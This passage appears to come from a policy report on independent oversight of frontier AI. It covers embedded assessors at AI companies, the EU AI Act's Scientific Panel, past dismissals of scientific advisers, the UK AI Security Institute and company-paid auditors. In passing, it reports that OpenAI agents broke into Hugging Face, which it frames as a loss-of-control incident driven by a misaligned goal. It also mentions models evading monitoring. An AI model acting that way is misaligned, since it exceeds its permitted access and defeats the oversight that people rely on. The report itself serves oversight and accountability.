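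An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. If, for example, an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI control over what its staff know but have not written down.

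NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

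Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's promise but welcomes them because OpenAI started them voluntarily. Mowshowitz is less sure about Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes the arrangement look more like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

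### What the public did not see

METR's first large assessment at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what embedding can produce. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

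METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. An outsider could have compared published test scores, but would not have had the internal figures on staff and computing power that help explain them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but cannot judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

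METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that expert assessors can replace public evidence. An accountant checks a company's books against established rules, but scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that a field this young cannot develop good safety standards if it relies on private judgement, because other scientists need to see the evidence to find the mistakes.

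If a scientific council could read the full reports, it could provide some of that criticism without publishing trade secrets. The assessors now answer mainly to the companies and the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is not a public authority.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, and Anthropic declined on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argues that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from Parliament.

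The European Commission may be in a stronger position, because it can demand information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the AI Act. That could well include an assessor's unredacted report. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by requiring companies to give the regulator every such report in full. They could also let the council read the reports under the same duty of confidentiality.

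### Who the assessors depend on

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Rules about grants and shares would not cover friendships, and banning such friendships would be hard to enforce in a field this small. A regulator could rotate the assessors and pair each team with one from elsewhere.

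Assessors who depend on invitations may avoid demands that could stop a company from inviting them back. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. The public officials on these teams would have less reason to worry about being invited back, but the EU would need to recruit enough people with the right skills.

The AI Office has started work on standards for outside evaluators. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Operational influence could be the hardest to avoid, since an embedded assessor uses the provider's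 building, computers and models.

A second workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluations, which the European Commission's *Call for participants* defines as those in which outsiders have employee-like access over an extended period. Transluce's pilot, as Transluce describes it, would not meet that definition. The Office wants to know how long assessors should stay, when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether assessors need cooling-off periods. It particularly invites people who have done such work or are about to. These people know the most about it, but they would be helping to write the standards for their own jobs.

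### Capture through information

Even if a regulator has the right to ask companies anything, they can still influence which questions it thinks to ask. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the influence of company money on academics, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven described officials deferring to the industry because of its status.

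These figures show how many experts raised each subject, not how often such influence changed a policy. But they suggest that looking only for bribes or job offers would miss much of what experts worry about. The interviewees mainly feared too little regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals at the expense of others.

A company can mislead without making a false statement. Suppose it runs ten tests for dangerous behaviour and finds failure rates of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 8, 12 and 24%. The average is 6%, but if the company reports only the six lowest rates, the average is 2%. An official who checks those six results for errors will find none. The official would learn more by asking for a list of every test the company had started, including those it abandoned. Medical regulators make drug companies register clinical trials for much the same reason.

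Wording can have a similar effect. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.2.

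In a study published in *Internet Policy Review* on 21 August 2026, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón examined the EU's AI Act, its 2025 code of practice and its 2019 ethics guidelines. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, they argue that large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of the rules. The companies help turn general duties into practical methods for assessing risk, and they own much of the computing infrastructure that European AI depends on. A government may therefore hesitate to adopt a rule that its main suppliers oppose.

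The Commission can reply that independent experts wrote the code after hearing from nearly 1,000 participants of many kinds. Providers that signed it also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply it consistently. The task force is useful for settling practical questions, but if companies discuss every difficulty there first, the Scientific Panel may see a problem only after they have agreed on how to describe it. The study analyses policy documents, so it can show that companies have a large role in the system but not that they weakened a particular rule.

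A second source of information is the best protection against a company's omissions. Earlier in 2026, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which secrets it could disclose. Comparing four companies makes it easier to notice when one has left something out. A council with access to the private reports could make that comparison without the companies' edits.

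### The companies' reply

Companies argue that rules written without them will be unworkable. Training a large model produces many checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. A rule requiring full safety tests on "every new version" could apply to each one, which might force a provider to stop training every few hours. A panel of professors might miss this problem, which an engineer would notice immediately.

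Companies also complain about rules they helped to discuss. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years, saying its rules were unclear and overlapping. The same month, Meta refused to sign the code of practice, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, so Meta's objection did not prove that the code was impossible to follow.

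A company that calls a rule "unworkable" may mean that it is technically impossible, that it costs too much, or that it would delay a profitable product. Only the first is mainly a question for engineers. The council should ask the company which step would fail, how long compliance would take and what the company does now. Former employees and embedded assessors can check the answers.

Competitors can also give regulators this knowledge, often without meaning to. If one provider already does what another calls impossible, the regulator knows that it can be done, or can at least ask a much better question. For example, OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no agreed standards. Anthropic has accepted terms for it, so a regulator could start by asking OpenAI which of those terms it cannot accept, and why.

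## Protecting the council from the government it advises

A government can control the council it appoints even if the council has no ties to companies. Officials can pick members who agree with them, decide which questions the council considers, run its secretariat, dismiss its members or disregard its advice. Governments in the United States and Britain have used most of these powers against scientific advisers since 2009. In one recent American case, the health secretary justified this by citing the advisers' ties to industry.

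### Dismissing the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, bases its vaccination schedules on this advice, and health insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 committee members.

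Kennedy explained the decision in a newspaper article that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also published. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and called it "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine". He cited a congressional investigation from 2000, which found that the CDC had given every member a conflict-of-interest waiver. Four of the eight members who voted on a rotavirus vaccine in 1997 had ties to companies developing rival products. In 2009 the department's inspector general found omissions in 97% of members' disclosure forms. Kennedy also gave a political reason, that without the dismissals the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028.

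Conflicts of interest had been a real problem on the committee, but they had become much less common by 2024. In *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, Kanter, who studied votes on the FDA's drug committees, and colleagues counted the conflicts that members declared between 2000 and 2024. According to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*, the rate of declared conflicts fell from a high of 42.8% in the early 2000s to 5% in 2024. Most of the conflicts involved research support. Personal income from vaccine makers has accounted for less than 1% since 2016. Think Global Health reports that only one of the 17 dismissed members had declared a potential conflict, and that she had stayed out of decisions on vaccines related to her research.

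The department did not identify any undeclared ties, although the inspector general had found that members may not declare everything. Its statement gave no details of conflicts among the members it was removing, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*. The committee also had a strict recusal rule, set out in CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*. Members with an interest in a vaccine could not discuss or vote on it, and could not vote on the manufacturer's other products or on competing vaccines. If particular members' ties were the problem, Kennedy could have enforced this rule or dismissed those members.

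### How a conflict rule becomes a pretext

Kennedy complained more broadly that the members, though mostly well-meaning, were immersed in "industry-aligned incentives and paradigms". This treats a shared outlook as a conflict of interest. The IPCC's policy would class it as bias, which is addressed by appointing a wider range of members. Such a broad definition of conflict could disqualify nearly anyone who has spent a career on vaccines, so the official who applies it can choose whom to remove. The EPA's 2017 directive against grant holders had a similar effect, since it excluded many academics but left scientists with industry funding eligible.

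One way to detect a pretext is to check whether the government holds the replacements to the same standard. Kennedy promised that the new members would not work directly for the vaccine industry. But two of the first eight, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Expert witnesses are normally paid, and a person who earns money from lawsuits against a company also has a financial interest, though one opposed to the company's.

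AI experts would be especially vulnerable to this tactic because so many have some link to a leading company. A government that disliked a panel's warnings could probably find a grant, a testing contract or a former job to hold against almost any member who had supported them. Strict rules are still worth having, but they should list the disqualifying ties in advance, and someone other than the government should decide whether a member has broken them.

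### Replacing the members, then bypassing them

Two days after the dismissals, Kennedy named eight new members, including several prominent critics of mRNA vaccines, Xtalks reports. More appointments followed in September 2025 and January 2026. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the changes in a federal court in Massachusetts. The judge compared the new appointments with the old procedure in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026). Choosing a member used to take about two years and involved an open call, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy announced the first replacements less than four months after taking office.

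Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members on the committee by early 2026 had meaningful experience with vaccines. Those without it included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a specialist in emergency medicine. In December 2025 the new committee voted 8–3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. It had already done the same for COVID-19 vaccination.

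The government then bypassed the committee it had chosen. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccinations it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. It acted on the advice of three officials who ran other health agencies, after the president had asked for a schedule closer to those of other countries. Kennedy had also ordered changes to COVID-19 recommendations in May 2025 without consulting the previous committee. Even members chosen for their views may be slow or ask for evidence, so a government may still find it easier not to consult them.

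On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken. The ruling relied partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires an advisory committee to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the work it has to do. Murphy accepted that an agency can strike this balance in many ways. But the committee's charter called for expertise in vaccines or immunisation, and the government had not explained why it abandoned its usual way of finding people with that expertise. The judge did not decide whether Kennedy had unduly influenced the committee.

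The administration appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. In the government's request for a quick hearing, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The appeals court heard the case on 6 October. Its chief judge doubted that Murphy had explained why the law allowed a court to block the appointees, according to Raymond (2026) in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings, because the government feared that a court would block any new members as well. The appeals court had not announced a decision by early December.

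The lawsuit restored the old vaccination schedule but did not reinstate the 17 dismissed experts. Courts had more power here than they would over most advisory bodies, because American law gives the vaccine committee's recommendations legal effects that an agency cannot produce alone. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can regulate models without its Scientific Panel, so if a court suspended a badly chosen panel, a Commission that wanted no alerts would lose very little.

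### Two replacements at the Environmental Protection Agency

The EPA has two main groups of outside scientists. The Science Advisory Board reviews the research behind its policies, and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee recommends limits on common air pollutants. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed the members of both, more than 40 people. He said the first Trump administration had politicised the appointments, partly through the directive on grant holders. He invited the dismissed members to reapply.

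In January 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, the EPA's acting head, James Payne, dismissed the members of both committees again. The agency said it was reversing the Biden administration's politicisation of the committees and wanted advice consistent with its legal obligations.

Regan had the stronger evidence, since federal courts had already ruled against the 2017 directive. But he dismissed everyone, including members whose selection nobody had faulted, and so gave the next administration a precedent. He could have reopened only the appointments that the directive had distorted and let the other members finish their terms.

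The clean air committee's advice on fine particles, a pollutant from vehicles, power stations and fires, changed along with its membership. In 2019 most of the Trump administration's appointees saw no need to tighten the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre. In 2022 all the new members thought that limit too weak, and most favoured one between 8 and 10. The EPA chose 9 in 2024. New studies had appeared between 2019 and 2022, so the change of members may explain only part of the difference. But when scientific advice changes with the president, companies and the public have reason to doubt both the old advice and the new.

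Two of the advisers Regan had dismissed, Louis Anthony Cox and Stanley Young, sued in 2021, arguing that the new committees were unbalanced, partly because they had no members from industry. In 2022 a federal judge refused to suspend the committees. A balance requirement is easier to enforce when a government appoints people without relevant expertise, as in the vaccine case, than when it replaces one group of qualified scientists with another.

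Congress wrote the clean air committee into law, so the EPA cannot abolish it on its own. The law also reserves seats for a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. But these provisions do not protect individual members from dismissal.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

The British government kept its Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs but dismissed the chair, the psychiatrist David Nutt, for speaking publicly. Ministers must consult the council before they change a drug's legal category. In 2008 the council advised leaving cannabis in class C, which carries the lightest penalties, but the government moved it to class B. Nutt criticised that decision in a lecture published in October 2009, in which he also argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy.

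The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt within days. Johnson's stated reason was that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Five other members of the council resigned over the next two weeks.

Johnson was right that ministers may reject scientific advice. They also have to consider policing, public opinion and the message that a change in the law would send, which are not questions for pharmacologists. A chair who keeps attacking a settled decision can also make it harder for ministers and advisers to trust each other. But Nutt gave the lecture as an academic, at a university, on the council's own subject, the relative harms of drugs. If advisers may discuss their evidence only while ministers agree with it, the public will hear mainly the government's account of why it rejected the advice.

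The government responded to the dispute in 2010 with principles for scientific advice. Under these principles, advisers may publish and discuss their research, and ministers should explain in public why they have rejected advice, but the principles are not law. In 2011 Parliament removed a requirement that the drugs council include people from particular professions, such as medicine and chemistry, which gave ministers more freedom in choosing its members.

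### The Commission's powers over the EU panel

There is no sign that the European Commission has tried to silence the Scientific Panel. But it could have reasons to in future, for instance if an alert threatened to disrupt trade talks with the United States or revealed that the AI Office had missed a danger. The table compares the Commission's powers under its own regulation with the limits on them.

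| Means of control | What the Commission or AI Office can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The Commission appoints every member and sets the number of seats for each term | Published criteria, national quotas and a maximum of 60 seats |
| Leadership | The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair | The panel recommends candidates by majority vote |
| Agenda | The Commission assigns tasks and may name rapporteurs | It must consult the chair, and members may start alerts themselves |
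| Secretariat | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run it, and it manages conflicts of interest | The panel votes on its own rules of procedure, though the secretariat must agree to them |
| Pay | The Commission pays for tasks that the AI Office has requested | None |
| Dismissal | The Commission or the AI Office may dismiss a member | The member must have broken the rules on independence, declarations or confidentiality, or have resigned |

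The members' right to start an alert is their best protection, because it prevents the AI Office from keeping a subject off the agenda by not asking about it. But the regulation provides payment only for rapporteurs and contributors on tasks the Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative work unpaid. The Commission could correct this by paying for any alert that a minimum number of members agree to prepare.

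The panel also has limited control over who becomes its chair, because the regulation does not specify what happens if the Commission dislikes the panel's recommendation. The Commission would benefit from a compliant chair, because it consults the chair when it picks rapporteurs and because members who want a hearing need the chair to request one from the secretariat.

The secretariat's control of conflicts of interest could matter more than either. If some members wanted to issue an alert about a model that the AI Office had already judged safe, the Office would help decide which of them had to recuse themselves from a vote that might embarrass it. Each recusal has the same effect as a vote against, so a strict interpretation of the conflict rules could defeat the alert. The Joint Research Centre is also part of the Commission, so sharing the work with it does not make the decision independent.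 An outside ethics committee would be better placed to judge members' conflicts.

The dismissal rules would have protected someone in Nutt's position fairly well, because a panel member who criticised EU policy in a lecture, using only published evidence, would not have broken any of them. A critic with a link to a provider would be less safe, because members must declare any interest that others might "reasonably" see as compromising their independence. An official looking for a reason to remove such a critic could argue that a minor omission broke this rule.

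The regulation does not give the accused member a hearing or an appeal. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does require the Commission to hear people and give reasons before it takes an individual measure against them, and a dismissed member could probably go to court. But a court case can easily take more than a year, and members serve for only two years.

Much of this control comes from the decision to put the AI Office inside the Commission. Novelli and colleagues expected this to give the Commission more oversight and day-to-day control than a separate agency would. They also cite research showing that most EU agencies keep strong ties to the Commission department responsible for their field, so moving the secretariat to an agency would help, but perhaps not much.

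### Longer terms and dismissal for cause

The Commission can change the panel without dismissing anyone, because all 60 terms end together in 2028 and it will decide which members to renew. Members who want a second term therefore have a reason not to annoy it, and a new set of members could take over without the publicity that followed Kennedy's dismissals.

Staggered terms, in which only some seats fall vacant at a time, make it slower for a government to change a council's majority through appointments. The American vaccine committee had them, which is why Kennedy complained of having to wait until 2028 for a majority. In the EU, the number of seats that fall vacant together matters because an alert needs 31 votes out of 60. If members served four years and half the seats fell vacant every two years, the Commission could appoint 30 members at once, and if all of them opposed an alert,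 the other 30 could not pass it. With six-year terms and 20 vacancies every two years, 40 members would remain after each round, so the Commission would need two rounds to block alerts this way. Non-renewable terms would also remove members' incentive to please the Commission in order to be reappointed.

Fixed terms give members little protection if the government can end them early. Kennedy did not have to prove misconduct by any of the 17 members, and the ruling in Massachusetts concerned only the people who replaced them. A law allowing dismissal only for cause, meaning a serious breach that the law defines, would have forced the department to make a case against each member. The EU regulation already lists grounds for dismissal, but the Commission and the AI Office decide whether they apply. The outside ethics committee should judge these cases too.

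Lawmakers should also put the main protections in legislation. In December 2025 the US government removed a regulation that had required agencies to write a plan for keeping each advisory committee balanced. The duty of balance itself survived because it is in a statute, which only Congress can change. The NRC committee's reviews of new reactors survived President Trump's 2025 order for the same reason. In the EU, Article 68 of the AI Act guarantees that the panel exists and that its members are independent, but the Commission's own regulation sets the details of terms and dismissals, and the Commission can amend that regulation with the approval of a committee of member states.

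A rule requiring balanced membership also needs someone who can enforce it. The medical groups could sue over the vaccine committee because its decisions directly affected their work. But EU courts usually require a person or organisation to show that a measure affects them individually, which would be difficult for a civil-society group objecting to the Commission's choice of AI experts.

### Publishing advice and giving reasons

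A government can ignore a well-protected council most easily if nobody knows what the council recommended. The EU panel's secretariat may withhold any part of an opinion that would reveal the "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase the regulation does not define. The phrase could reasonably cover a weakness in the EU's cyber defences, but an official might also apply it to advice that would upset a trading partner or a European AI company. If the secretariat had to say publicly when it withheld part of an opinion and which exception it was using, the panel and journalists could at least question the decision.

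The EU's courts have also limited how an institution can disregard scientific advice. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), which concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark had banned it because resistant bacteria might spread from animals to people. An EU scientific committee concluded that its use posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the Council of the EU banned it throughout the EU. Pfizer, the only producer, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

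The court held that the scientists' opinion did not bind the Council, because scientists have expertise but no democratic or political responsibility. But an institution that disregards such an opinion must give specific reasons and support them with evidence of at least equal scientific quality. Pfizer lost because the Council had relied on other scientific reports and on parts of the committee's own analysis.

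This duty would probably help AI companies more than it would help the panel. If the panel advised that a model did not carry systemic risk and the Commission designated it anyway, the provider could go to court and demand a proper scientific explanation. If the AI Office closed an alert from the panel, the provider would have no reason to complain, and the panel has no legal personality with which to sue. A court might also find that closing an alert does not change anyone's legal position and so cannot be challenged.

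The Commission could fill this gap by amending its regulation to require the AI Office to give the panel at least its reasons for closing an alert. The Office already has to give reasons when it refuses to let a national authority use the panel's experts. American law has a stronger version of this duty for air pollution. When the EPA proposes a limit that differs in an important respect from the clean air committee's recommendation, it must explain why in the published proposal. This duty applies even if the committee does not sue, but an administration that has just replaced all the members may have few disagreements with the committee to explain.

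## Whether a part-time council can keep up

A council that is independent of companies and government can still be too slow to be useful. The EU took nearly nine months after applications closed to appoint the members of its Scientific Panel. In that time OpenAI, Google and Anthropic introduced at least seven leading models, about one every five weeks: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, GPT-5.2 in December, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview by the end of April 2026.

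The Commission most needed independent advice on Mythos, a model Anthropic held back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* cites press reports that Anthropic briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities and that a European Parliament committee invited the company to a hearing. The Commission therefore heard about the model from Anthropic before it had a panel to ask for a second opinion.

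The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes a small-business association calling the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". The panel discussed such incidents at its special meeting on 9 October.

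The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members also have other jobs, was faster. It published a brief on the break-in, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, about two months after the event. In it, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio argued that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The UN panel had started four months earlier and had no enforcement work, but a part-time body can evidently respond to an incident within a couple of months if it is free to choose its subject and publish what it writes.

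The council also has less to keep up with than the rate of new releases suggests, because a company's successive models share many training methods. A discovery about how one model evades monitoring may well apply to the next, and advice on testing methods can stay useful for longer than any one model. Delay matters more for alerts. If members took four weeks to draft an alert and one to vote on it, and the AI Office used its full two weeks, the decision would come after seven weeks. By then the provider might already have a newer model, though the old one would probably still be in use.

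### Members' time and pay

The European Commission asked members in its call for applications to attend meetings "systematically", prepare for them and comment on drafts, but did not estimate how many days this would take. If each of the sixty members could spare two days a month, they would provide 1,440 days a year, the equivalent of six or seven full-time staff. That is little more than one full-time person for each of the five areas in which the panel is planning work.

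The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests, and otherwise covers only members' travel and, in some cases, subsistence. The regulation does not set a day rate, but its preamble refers to Article 237 of the EU's financial rules. Under that article, CINEA, an EU agency for climate and infrastructure projects, pays outside experts up to €450 a day (CINEA, *Experts*). The Commission's funding portal lists the same figure as the standard rate, so panel members probably get something similar.

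Members of the AI panel who travel to Brussels for a meeting receive only expenses. But under rules that the European Commission (2009) set for its older scientific committees, members received €385 for each day of a meeting, or more than €450 in today's money. Rapporteurs also received a separate payment that depended on the difficulty of the task.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. A salary of $1 million is about $4,500 per working day, more than eight times the €450 rate. Most panel members have university salaries and did not join for the money, but their universities may be reluctant to release them for so much time.

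The pay rule could also affect what members choose to investigate. The AI Office can ask members to warn of systemic risks, so it could pay them to look into a danger it already suspects. Members who look into a danger the Office has overlooked are not paid, although their warning would be far more useful. National authorities can also ask for members' help, and may have to pay for it at the Commission's rate, according to ai-act-law.eu. That paid work gives members another reason to put off their own investigations.

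### The AI Office's staff

The panel's slow start would matter less if the AI Office had plenty of scientists of its own. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work* that the office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit does not seem to have grown much since. Uuk (2026) cites in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* a *New York Times* article from late September that put the unit's staff at about 40.

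The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the EU AI Office's compliance and safety units.

Pay is only one obstacle to hiring. Transformer found that the Office's job advertisements offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, which is good pay in most fields but not in AI. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In the summer of 2026, the Commission was still recruiting for the safety unit on one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total (European Commission, 2026).

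The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer than the search for the panel. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, on 31 July 2026. The same administration would have to recruit the staff of any permanent EU institute, so replacing the panel with one would not by itself speed up hiring.

### Britain's move from a council to an institute

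Britain began with the AI Council, which the government set up in 2019 and whose members, experts from universities, business and public bodies, advised ministers part-time. In December 2022 the council sent ministers a memo urging rapid action on foundation models. Four months later, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023) set out the reasons on the council's behalf. It argued that a few large companies led development because the models cost so much to build, and that without its own technical capability the government would face a gap that became harder to close each year. The first use it proposed for this capability was a "proving ground" for rigorous testing of models.

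The government had already announced a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023. The council welcomed it and offered its network of experts to help, so it evidently expected to work alongside the new body, but the council's work ended that year. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 (OECD, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)*, 2026). The council had correctly told ministers what they lacked, but it could not test models itself.

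The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and companies let it test leading models before release. Transformer attributes the institute's quick growth partly to pay above normal civil-service levels and to its freedom to hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office staff moved to the institute in 2025.

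Within six days of Anthropic announcing Mythos, the institute published detailed tests of the model's cyber capabilities, according to an analysis by Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain that the Future of Life Institute summarises. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. The EU panel could not have produced such tests in six days, and probably not in six months, because the regulation gives it no laboratory or computing budget.

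That budget can change the result of a test. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which the institute warned that low-budget evaluations can make a model look less capable than it is. One reason is that a larger budget pays for more attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 23% in five attempts and 92% in fifty. An evaluator who can pay for only five attempts might therefore report that the model failed, even though a criminal who paid for fifty would probably succeed with it.

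But the institute has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they trained their models, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. The institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies, although the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised "publicly accountable evaluations" when ministers founded it. There are good reasons to keep a method of attack secret, but a body that relies on companies' goodwill may also be tempted to withhold results that would embarrass them.

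Farrell therefore suggests combining British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers. Three civil-society groups, including Pour Demain, made a related request in an open letter in November 2026. According to Uuk, the signatories pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. Verification needs permanent staff with equipment, and sixty part-time experts meeting every few months could only advise on how to do it.

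### Outside auditors

The United States has chosen a third approach. Six of the companies that signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards.

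Since the companies hire the auditors, they will presumably choose and pay them, as companies usually do with financial auditors. This saves public money and avoids the AI Office's recruitment problems, because an audit firm can match market salaries. But it also gives auditors a reason to please the companies they audit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured this effect in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the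 factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much was due to the method of payment alone. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging whether a model might deceive its users, although an auditor has more room to be generous when the judgement is harder to check.

A government could copy the Gujarat scheme by charging AI companies a fee and assigning auditors itself. But it would need enough qualified auditors, and according to Lawfare, the pool of independent evaluators who can assess leading models is even thinner than the AI Office's staff. Several of the best already work as embedded assessors at OpenAI or Anthropic.

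### What a council would still add

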